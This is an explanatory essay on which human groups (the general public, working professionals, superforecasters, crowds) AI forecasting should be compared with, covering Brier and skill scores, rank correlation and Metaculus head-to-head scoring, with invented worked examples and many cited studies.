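# Which human forecasters should AI be compared with?

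## What a human baseline is and how forecasts are scored

Researchers regularly test AI systems against people at forecasting. The AI and the people answer the same questions about the future, usually with probabilities or a ranking, and a formula scores their answers once the outcomes are known. The formulas are old and fairly uncontroversial, but there is much less agreement about which people to compare AI with. The same AI result can count as a success or a failure depending on which people are chosen.

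The claim "AI can predict which products will sell" could mean that the AI does better than chance, better than the people paid to make such predictions (marketers, product managers, investors and analysts), or better than anyone, including the few people with exceptional forecasting records. An AI that beats chance may still do worse than an average product manager, or beat the product manager but do worse than the best forecasters.

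Sometimes a result sounds like this claim but supports none of the three readings. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) play consumers and react to personal care products. They compared the reactions with 57 real surveys, in which 9,300 responses recorded how likely people thought they were to buy. To measure "human test–retest reliability", the researchers repeatedly split the human respondents into random halves and correlated the two halves' product averages. This correlation is a ceiling because two samples of real people never agree perfectly. The AI's correlation with the human answers was about 90% of that ceiling.

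The calculation doesn't use any sales figures. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the result doesn't mean AI predicts purchases with 90% accuracy. The AI also couldn't have beaten the panel on this measure, because the panel's answers were treated as the correct ones.

### Human baselines and comparison groups

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people, called the comparison group, on the same task as the AI. It serves as the reference for the AI's result. A general impression that marketers are bad at predicting demand doesn't qualify because it isn't a measurement, nor does a score for unspecified "humans". Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position* and argue that the usual methods are not rigorous enough to support the "super-human" claims people often make for AI models.

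Researchers disagree about whom to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, instead used 24 people who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the baseline is the best human attempt.

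Using the best human attempt as the baseline raises the bar more than it may seem to. Suppose that two people and an AI are equally good, and luck decides who does best on a given task. The AI will then beat both people only one time in three. Compared with the average human attempt, the same AI would be rated as equal.

Some researchers recruit more than one group. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, collected separate forecasts from the general public and from superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Using separate groups makes it harder to treat the result as a measure of human ability in general. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the impression that there is one standard human capability.

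### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the most common score for probability forecasts. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

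Suppose a forecaster gives the chance that each of three new products will sell 10,000 units in its first year:

- Product A: the forecast is 80%, and it reaches the target. The squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Product B: the forecast is 30%, and it falls short. The squared gap is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
- Product C: the forecast is 60%, and it falls short. The squared gap is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, so 0.25 stands for chance on this scale. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

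Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.20. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

### The skill score and the choice of reference

A Brier score of 0.16 means little without something to set it against. Some questions are easy, and anyone can get a low score on whether the sun will rise. The skill score deals with this by dividing by the score of a reference forecast on the same questions:

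skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

The result is the share of the reference's error that the forecaster removes. Zero means no improvement on the reference, 100% means perfect forecasts, and a negative number means the reference did better.

In an invented example, an AI forecasts which of a set of new products will succeed and gets a Brier score of 0.10. Four references are available for the same questions. The working forecasters are people who make such predictions as part of an ordinary job.

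| Reference (all figures invented) | Reference's Brier score | AI's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (always 50%) | 0.25 | 60% |
| Working forecasters | 0.18 | 44% |
| A market price | 0.10 | 0% |
| Elite forecasters | 0.08 | −25% |

The AI is the same in every row. Someone writing a press release could truthfully report that it has 44% less error than the professionals, and a critic, just as truthfully, that it is 25% worse than the best people.

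These percentages need careful comparison because each is a share of a different quantity. Measured against chance, the elite forecasters' skill is 1 − 0.08/0.25, or 68%, and the AI's is 60%. Measured against the elite forecasters, the AI's skill is minus 25%. Both comparisons describe the same gap of 0.02, but the second looks much worse because it divides the gap by the elite forecasters' small error of 0.08 instead of the 0.25 expected from chance.

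Chance is also a weaker reference than it looks, because most outcomes don't have even odds. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. If only one product in ten in the invented set succeeded, a person who knew nothing else about the products could forecast 10% for each and score 0.09. The AI's score of 0.10 would be slightly worse, despite its 60% skill against chance.

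Brier made this kind of comparison in the original paper. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on a version of the scale that runs to 2 instead of 1, which doubles every score. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Dividing one score by the other cancels the doubling, so the forecaster's skill over the base rate was about 55%. Measured against a constant 50% forecast, it would have been 62%. As Brier noted, the 30% was known only in hindsight. A forecaster who relied on a past rain frequency of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.42.

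Higher scores are better on some published scales and worse on others. The research group Epoch AI now presents ForecastBench results on an index where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, so higher is better. A score of 60% on that index is not equivalent to the 60% skill in the table.

### Rankings and head-to-head scores

Often a decision requires a ranking rather than a probability. For example, a company that has five product ideas and money for two wants to know which are the best. The usual measure for this is rank correlation, which is how closely a predicted order matches the real one. It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a fully reversed order, and 0 on average for a random order.

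The common version of rank correlation, due to Charles Spearman, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank. Suppose an analyst ranks five products by expected sales and puts the eventual best seller third, the second-best first, the third-best second, and the last two in their right places. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

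The share of pairs in the right order is easier to picture than the rank correlation. Five products make ten pairs, and the analyst ranked eight of them correctly. Guessing would get about five right, so it would score about 50% on this measure and about zero on rank correlation. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) also converts rank correlations into shares of pairs. The best AI model in its tournament on Kickstarter ventures had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes, which put nearly four of every five pairs in the right order.

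Forecasts can rank outcomes correctly even when the numbers are far off. An analyst who predicts that every product will sell ten times as many units as it does can still have a rank correlation of 1. Those forecasts would help a company choose between products, but they would be useless for deciding how many to manufacture.

A head-to-head score measures one forecaster directly against another. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses one to compare AI bots with its Pro forecasters, people it pays and selects for their strong records there. When a question resolves Yes, the bot's score is 100 × ln(bot's probability / Pro's probability), where ln is the natural logarithm. When it resolves No, the formula uses their probabilities of No instead. Zero means equal performance, and a positive score means that the bot did better. If a bot says 80% and a Pro says 60%, the bot scores 29 if the event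 happens and −69 if it does not. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the score if the forecast is right and lowers it sharply if wrong.

In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten bots averaged −1.25 against a team of ten Pros, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. A bot would get roughly that score for saying 79% when the Pros said 80%, on something that then happened. The score measures only how accurate the two sides were relative to each other, not whether either was any good. Two forecasters who both said 50% on every question would score zero against each other.

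### One AI against one person, or against a crowd

Both of those teams were aggregates, which changes the test. The crowd median is the middle forecast of a group, and it is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Three people forecast three questions, and the table gives the probability that each assigned to what happened.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Median |
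|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Question 3 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.090 |

Over the whole set of questions, the median forecast has less than half the error of any member. Someone beats the median on every question, but it is a different person each time, and each of them also makes one forecast that is far off, which the median leaves out.

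An AI with a Brier score of 0.12 would have a skill of 39% against each of the three people, but minus 33% against the median of their forecasts. One could accurately report either that the AI beat every human forecaster or that it lost to the human forecasters.

Taking the median helps only if people make different mistakes. Had all three said 30% on the third question, the median would also have been 30%. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much crowds gain in practice, with nearly 2,000 participants and 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. On a single question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over a full set of 20 questions on one subject, it beat about 85% of individuals. Only five of the 50 subjects involved predicting events (most were things like the age of a building or the breed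 of a dog), so these percentages may not carry over to forecasting. The crowd did worse when participants could see its running answer before giving their own, presumably because they then made more of the same mistakes.

Averaging can improve AI forecasts too. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Metaculus Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the differences are noisy. Comparing one AI with a human crowd, or an AI team with one person, therefore mixes forecasting ability with the benefit of averaging.

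### Why forecasting allows a clean comparison

All of these scores need an outcome, and in forecasting neither the humans nor the AI can control it or look it up in advance. Karger and colleagues use only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast, so the answer cannot have been in the AI's training data. Until a question taken from a prediction market resolves, they score each forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, so these interim scores measure agreement with the human crowd. Forecasts of a product's sales can be scored only if the product is launched.

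Judgments often have no outcome to be scored against. For *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three experts spent about 58 hours deciding whether AI-written software met its requirements, then another 28.5 hours debating their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which became the final human verdict. An AI judge that disagrees with such a verdict is marked wrong, even if the experts were mistaken. Inventions are even harder to score, because an idea's worth becomes clear only after someone has built it, and by then the result also depends on how well they built it.

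## The case for comparing AI with the best human forecasters

A claim that AI forecasts better than people is a claim about human ability, and the best evidence of that ability comes from people with excellent records working under good conditions. Similarly, a critic who cites a failed AI forecast as evidence that a task is beyond AI has to find people who got it right, because otherwise the event may have been unpredictable for everyone.

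In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested LLMs on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's, but they were significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. Those models are long out of date, but the study shows that comparing AI only with a crowd can suggest that it has surpassed human forecasters when experts are still better.

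Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, thinks comparing AI with the best humans matters especially in forecasting. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, he argues that beating a person at a quiz show proves little, since an AI's training covers so much information. But the questions in forecasting tournaments are about messy human affairs, and nobody knows the answers yet.

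### Where the elite came from

For a long time it was unclear whether elite forecasters existed. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Some were five-year forecasts, for example of whether apartheid would end without violence. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

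Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study gave the experts little reason to excel, although many people took it to show that political forecasting is hopeless. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and there was no contest. The next project aimed for "optimal, not typical, performance".

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions that IARPA chose, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best combined forecasts, counted daily, were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases. They beat the simple average of its control group, people who worked alone without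 training, by 60%.

Much of that lead came from the statistical methods used to combine people's forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment, training and teamwork with roughly 10% each, and better combining methods with a further 35% over plain averaging. One such method pushes the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the Project picked its superforecasters after the first year by taking the five best performers from each of 12 experimental groups. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, spent the second year in five elite teams of 12. The table shows average Brier scores for that year, halved to convert the researchers' 0-to-2 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. The columns show when people made the forecasts while a question was open.

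| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone were only a little better than someone who always says 50%. The superforecasters had 46% less error than these people that week and 73% less in the last week. The absolute gap hardly changed (0.105 at first and 0.095 at the end). The percentage grew because everyone's error shrank as the deadline approached.

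If the 60 had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average afterward. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that this did not happen in either of the next two years. However, joining an elite team may have raised their scores and hidden some of the fall.

Better evidence of skill comes from a study that excluded the elite teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 participants over two years. After 25 questions had closed, they selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions. Training and teamwork may explain part of the gap, since many people stayed in the same experimental condition.

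It is less clear that superforecasters beat specialists. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found strong evidence that top forecasters outperform the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that they outperform experts in the relevant field. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Project, acknowledges that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst. Superforecasters are the best forecasters anyone has measured at scale, but others may be better on particular subjects.

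### What training, teams and updating add

If short training can make people noticeably better, an untrained comparison group understates what people can do. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Developing expert political judgment* by randomly assigning people to training or no training in four successive years of the tournament. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from base rates, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% to 12% better in the first two years and 6% to 7% better in the last two.

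In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison with similar past cases tended to be more accurate, but those that cited the course's lessons on political actors and institutions did not. The principles weren't randomly assigned, so people may have used comparison mainly on questions where similar past cases were easy to find.

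Teamwork helped more than training. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone but see how others had forecast, and some to discuss the questions in teams. Team members made the most accurate individual forecasts, and people who worked alone without seeing others' forecasts made the least accurate ones. Seeing other people's views can improve each person's forecast but make the crowd's combined answer worse, as it did in the study by Simoiu and colleagues. Training added little to teamwork in the second year, when trained and untrained teams had the same score in the last week.

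The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Updating matters because old forecasts become outdated. When participants gave a forecast of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% when it was close to ending.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that the best forecasters revise often and by small amounts. They reported in Scientific American that people randomly assigned to an hour of training made smaller, more frequent revisions and became more accurate. Because the trial randomised the training, not the revisions, it can't show how much of the gain came from revising differently. Chang and colleagues found signs that more frequent forecasting explained part of the benefit of training in two of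 the four years they studied.

Mellers and others concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", so recruiting people with strong track records is not enough to get the best human performance. The forecasters also need time, colleagues and a reason to keep checking the news.

### A median or a team?

People who agree that AI should be compared with elite forecasters still disagree about what those forecasters should be doing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, uses the superforecaster median as a reference point. In a survey published in February 2026, it asked when AI would surpass that median. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July, the Institute thought that AI had probably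 matched skilled human forecasters on its test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

Good Judgment wants a more demanding human baseline. The superforecasters behind the ForecastBench median worked without teams in a single session in 2024, and about eight answered each question. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company says that even its most basic assignments usually involve 16 or more superforecasters per question. They update their forecasts as news arrives, and the company combines the results using more advanced methods. It also objects to how ForecastBench compares humans with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in a demanding baseline, but the trials do support its view that teams and updating improve accuracy.

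An AI that matches the median has matched a group of excellent forecasters who worked separately and answered once, but it might not match the same people working as a team over three months.

### Are skilled people already near the limit?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they use simple automated tools. The prediction doesn't cover product sales or share prices, and under it AI could still match people or beat them narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that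 don't match how often events happen).

Their argument is that some events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to it. The Brier score makes this easy to write down. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If an event has a true probability of 70%, someone who says 75% expects a score of 0.2125, while a perfect forecaster expects 0.21. Even a perfect AI could therefore improve on that person's expected score by only about 1%. Chess has no comparable element of chance, so a stronger player can keep increasing their lead.

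The claim that people are already near the limit of accuracy is the weak point, because nobody can observe *p*. Experts in Tetlock's first study barely beat chance, and that could easily have been mistaken for the limit. Some forecasters in the later tournament did much better, although their questions typically closed within months instead of years. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no one knows how close geopolitical forecasting is to the best possible accuracy.

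One forecasting question asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A single outcome can't show whether 20% was right and the unlikely thing happened, or whether everyone missed warning signs.

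The limit also depends on how much of the available information a forecaster can process. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one tournament question, and estimates that an LLM can do a week of his research in half an hour. If that kind of reading changes forecasts, skilled people may be near the limit of what a person can learn in a few evenings, while an AI could still find much more. Whether it does seems to be the main point of disagreement, and better arguments about chance won't resolve it.

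AI matching the best human forecasters would be consistent with either view. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case. He proposes watching whether AI then levels off around the best humans, which would suggest they are right, or keeps improving, which would suggest they are wrong. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

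Forecasters of different skill can also appear equal by chance on very unpredictable questions. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 70% and 75% about events whose true probability is 70%. The first is better, but the expected lead would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 1,300 independent questions. The IARPA tournament had 199 in its first two years. A tie on such questions is therefore weak evidence of equal skill. It is stronger evidence if superforecasters clearly beat the general public on the same questions, because that shows skill could affect the results.

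### Objections to using the elite

The sixty people were selected from more than 2,000 volunteers, who already needed a university degree to enter, so they are not typical. This doesn't weaken a claim about the limits of human ability, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use an AI. Alexander points out that consulting human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few institutions do it, and only for a few important questions. An AI forecast about efforts to prevent the common cold took him five minutes and cost $8. For most decisions, the realistic alternative to the AI is a busy colleague or no forecast at all. Defenders of the comparison with elite forecasters should concede this, and insist only that being more useful than the available alternatives doesn't make an AI better than people at forecasting.

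A harder problem is that nobody seems to have identified a comparable group of top product forecasters. The Project could find its superforecasters because thousands of people answered the same questions and got their scores within months. Participants had attempted an average of 15 questions by the time the gap between the best and worst became visible. A product manager might need many years to see 15 launches, and colleagues elsewhere would be forecasting different ones. Superforecasters might do well on products too, since skill in the tournament carried over between regions and types of question, but those questions were all about politics and economics. A company could copy the method by having many people forecast the same launches and retesting the best of them on the next batch. Until someone does, anyone claiming that AI beats the best product forecasters will have no measured group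 to compare it with.

Finally, people can use AI themselves, so the best human forecasters may be able to do better than anyone has done unaided. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI assistance with 991 online participants, who forecast six quantities such as a stock index and the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got a weaker model that refused to forecast.

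Participants with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those with the deliberately bad one had an average error 28% lower. The bad assistant did better only because of one question, about Bitcoin's computing power, which seems to have confused many participants. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The researchers had expected weaker forecasters to benefit more, but they found no significant difference by skill.

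The study is only indirect evidence about the ceiling. The participants were not superforecasters, and the researchers judged their skill from a few short questions. No group worked without AI, and the main analysis didn't test whether people with the assistant beat the assistant alone. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that any human contribution may be temporary. They note that in chess, people and computers working together had an edge for about ten years, until computers played just as well without human help.

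AI assistance also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction harder to test. If the "simple automated tools" include the AI under test, a human team can copy its forecasts and never lose. The prediction can fail only if the team works without that AI, or overrules it and is wrong.

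## The case for comparing AI with the people who do the work now

A company deciding whether to let an AI pick its next product needs to know whether the AI would choose better than whoever chooses now, usually a marketer, a manager or an analyst. It doesn't need to know how good human forecasting can get. Music and entertainment companies often rely on marketers' judgment instead of statistics to forecast demand, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *What’s Better at Predicting a Hit—Statistical Models or People?* (2015). *AI-PRISM*, from the product developers' association PDMA, describes managers who kept AI out of decisions about investing in new products. They seemed either to distrust it or to think they could do better.

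### What would happen without the AI

Suppose a company often has to choose which of two products will sell better. Its marketers are right 52 times in 100, an AI is right 60 times, and the world's best forecaster, who isn't available to the company, is right 75 times. (These figures are invented.) Switching from the marketers to the AI gains the company eight right choices per hundred, however accurate the best forecaster is. So the 15-choice gap between the AI and that forecaster is no reason to keep the marketers.

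The forecaster's 75 would matter if the company could hire them, even just for its biggest launches. It also shows that a better AI is possible.

The eight is a net figure. If the AI and the marketers make their mistakes independently, the AI will be right on about 29 launches that the marketers would have got wrong, and wrong on about 21 that they would have got right. The switch could still lose money if those 21 included the most expensive launches.

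New mistakes can also do more harm than old ones because people blame the AI for them. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) works through an invented case of clinicians reading scans for cancer. In every 1,000 patients, the AI leads the clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. If only the diagnoses are counted, the average benefit per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But Lehner and Yeo assume that reviews discover 80% of the misses caused by the AI and only 1% of the cancers found because of it, and that each discovered miss does the clinic great harm. These effects lower the clinic's figure to 0.15, so the clinic would do better without the AI even though its patients would do worse.

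Lehner and Yeo think something like this happened to Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. A study in September 2023 found that its taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise taxi that dragged them about 20 feet. California pulled the company's license, and GM later gave up on self-driving taxis.

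However, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes Cruise's safety record as worse than that of its rival Waymo. A city that can have Waymo's taxis should compare Cruise with them as well as with human drivers.

In One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, proposes comparing AI with "the best available human that is actually able to help", and says that many people have nobody available. Someone starting a business alone might otherwise guess which product to pick, so the AI in the example would gain them ten right choices per hundred instead of eight. Mollick presents the standard as a way to decide when AI is worth trying, and says he has only hints that AI meets it in entrepreneurship and coaching.

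### The charge of a double standard

Critics sometimes say that AI can't predict hits even though nobody has measured how well the experts predict them. An AI that missed the year's biggest song may still be as good as record executives if few of them predicted it either.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, criticizes *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Narayanan and Kapoor, and argues that AI should be judged against current practice, which he thinks is usually worse. He also argues that an algorithm's faults are easier to find and repair than a person's. For example, researchers discovered that a US healthcare algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and they were able to reformulate it.

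*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for one version of the double standard, in which people expect near-perfect performance from an AI while ignoring similar human mistakes. Unequal test conditions can also make a comparison unfair to AI. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at complicated grammar after getting instructions, training and feedback that the models did not receive. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

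The charge holds whenever the critic's conclusion depends on people doing better. A critic who argues that an AI is bad at picking hits, so marketers should do it instead, needs to measure how well both of them pick, but often has a measurement only for the AI. AI's defenders need both measurements too. Inzlicht's main examples are decisions such as hiring and parole, which can't show that an AI beats marketers at picking products.

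The charge of excusing human forecasters doesn't apply to someone who thinks nobody can make the prediction. On their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize a chapter of their book on why prediction is hard "with or without AI", including predictions of which books and films will succeed. By Inzlicht's own account, they would replace some predictions, both human and AI, with lotteries after an initial selection. They may be wrong about how predictable these things are, but they aren't excusing people from a standard they apply to AI.

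A critic also doesn't need a human baseline to show that a reported result is false. Researchers at Princeton University re-examined a model that was supposed to predict hit songs. Its developers had added artificial examples to their data before setting some aside for the test, so the test songs were far too similar to the songs the model had learned from. With that error corrected, the model did little better than random, so the original claim was wrong regardless of how well record executives predict hits.

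Other criticisms measure AI against its sellers' promises, which is fair for judging the advertising but incomplete for deciding whether to use the AI. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes the book's claim that predictive AI "not only does not work today, but will likely never work". Narayanan and Kapoor define snake oil as AI that doesn't and can't work "as advertised". If a company sold the AI in the example as 90% accurate, the advertisement would be badly misleading, but a buyer who switched to it would still make eight more right choices per hundred.

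### Average adults, typical professionals and the top tenth

"Human level" can refer to at least three groups, and published definitions differ on which one they use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match "a well-educated adult" in the range and quality of its thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, compares AI systems' scores with the range of scores in a sample of adults with a secondary education. It doesn't recommend using this comparison to decide where to use AI, and says developers must also test a system on the actual work.

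*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI with skilled people. Its lowest level of AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, but a "Competent" system must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out anyone who isn't fluent. The 50th percentile on this scale is therefore a typical skilled person, whereas in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* it is only a typical adult with a secondary education.

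The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher standard. Its AGI milestone, published in June 2026, requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

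Those dates are weak evidence of when AI will beat good marketers, because AI falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the milestone. The Institute's post is also inconsistent about the standard. A footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, which one professional in ten exceeds, and the top performer may be much better.

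The table adds two groups to the invented example. The AI gets 60 choices right in every row.

| Comparison group (invented figures) | Right choices per 100 | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 50 | +10 |
| Typical marketer | 52 | +8 |
| Marketer at the 90th percentile | 63 | −3 |
| Best forecaster | 75 | −15 |

This AI has reached "human level" by the first two standards and missed it by the others. But to support a claim about the top tenth of marketers, a researcher has to identify them, and the top scorers on a short test are mostly lucky. If every marketer had exactly a 52% chance of being right each time, about 8% of them would still score at least 68%, or 17 out of 25.

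### When the professionals are close to chance

In the example, the AI beats the marketers without being very accurate. A coin toss would get 50 of the 100 choices right, so the marketers beat chance by two choices and the AI by ten. An advertisement could truthfully say that the AI has five times the marketers' edge over chance, even though it still gets 40 choices wrong. If the marketers had been right 80 times and the AI 82, the AI would have shown far more ability, but switching to it would gain only two correct choices instead of eight.

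The replacement argument works for a company that only needs AI to make better choices than its marketers, even if AI isn't good at predicting sales. But a reader who sees "AI beats marketers" may conclude that AI can predict what will sell, which the comparison doesn't show.

Reporting chance beside the professional baseline solves most of this problem. Someone who sees chance at 50, the professionals at 52 and the AI at 60 can tell that switching to the AI is worthwhile and that the AI is only modestly accurate. Csaszar and colleagues marked chance on the charts that compare AI models with people in their Kickstarter tournament.

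Comparing AI with the average of the people who do the work now can hide a few who are good. Suppose a company has ten marketers. Eight of them are right 50 times in 100 and two are right 60 times, so the average is 52. If the company knew who the best two were, it could let them make every choice and match an AI that is right 60 times. The AI should therefore be compared with the best arrangement the company could really make, which may be better than its current one. Differences between individuals can be large. The rank correlations of the three investors in the Kickstarter tournament ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, although with only 30 ventures some of that spread could be luck.

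Finding the two good marketers would take a long time. A marketer who is right 60% of the time needs about 100 choices before the expected lead over a coin toss reaches twice its standard error. Establishing the AI's smaller lead over the marketers' average would take about 300 choices, if their mistakes are independent. Few companies face that many choices, let alone launch both products each time to see which sells better. The main practical weakness of the replacement argument is that it depends on the difference between two success rates, and the company may not know either.

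### Who counts as a professional

Researchers who can't test a company's own staff have to recruit substitutes, often online. For the Kickstarter tournament, Csaszar and colleagues recruited 368 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All worked full-time, had managerial experience and said they had experience evaluating business alternatives. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks or seemed to have used AI, leaving 346. Each of those had made three comparisons for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus.

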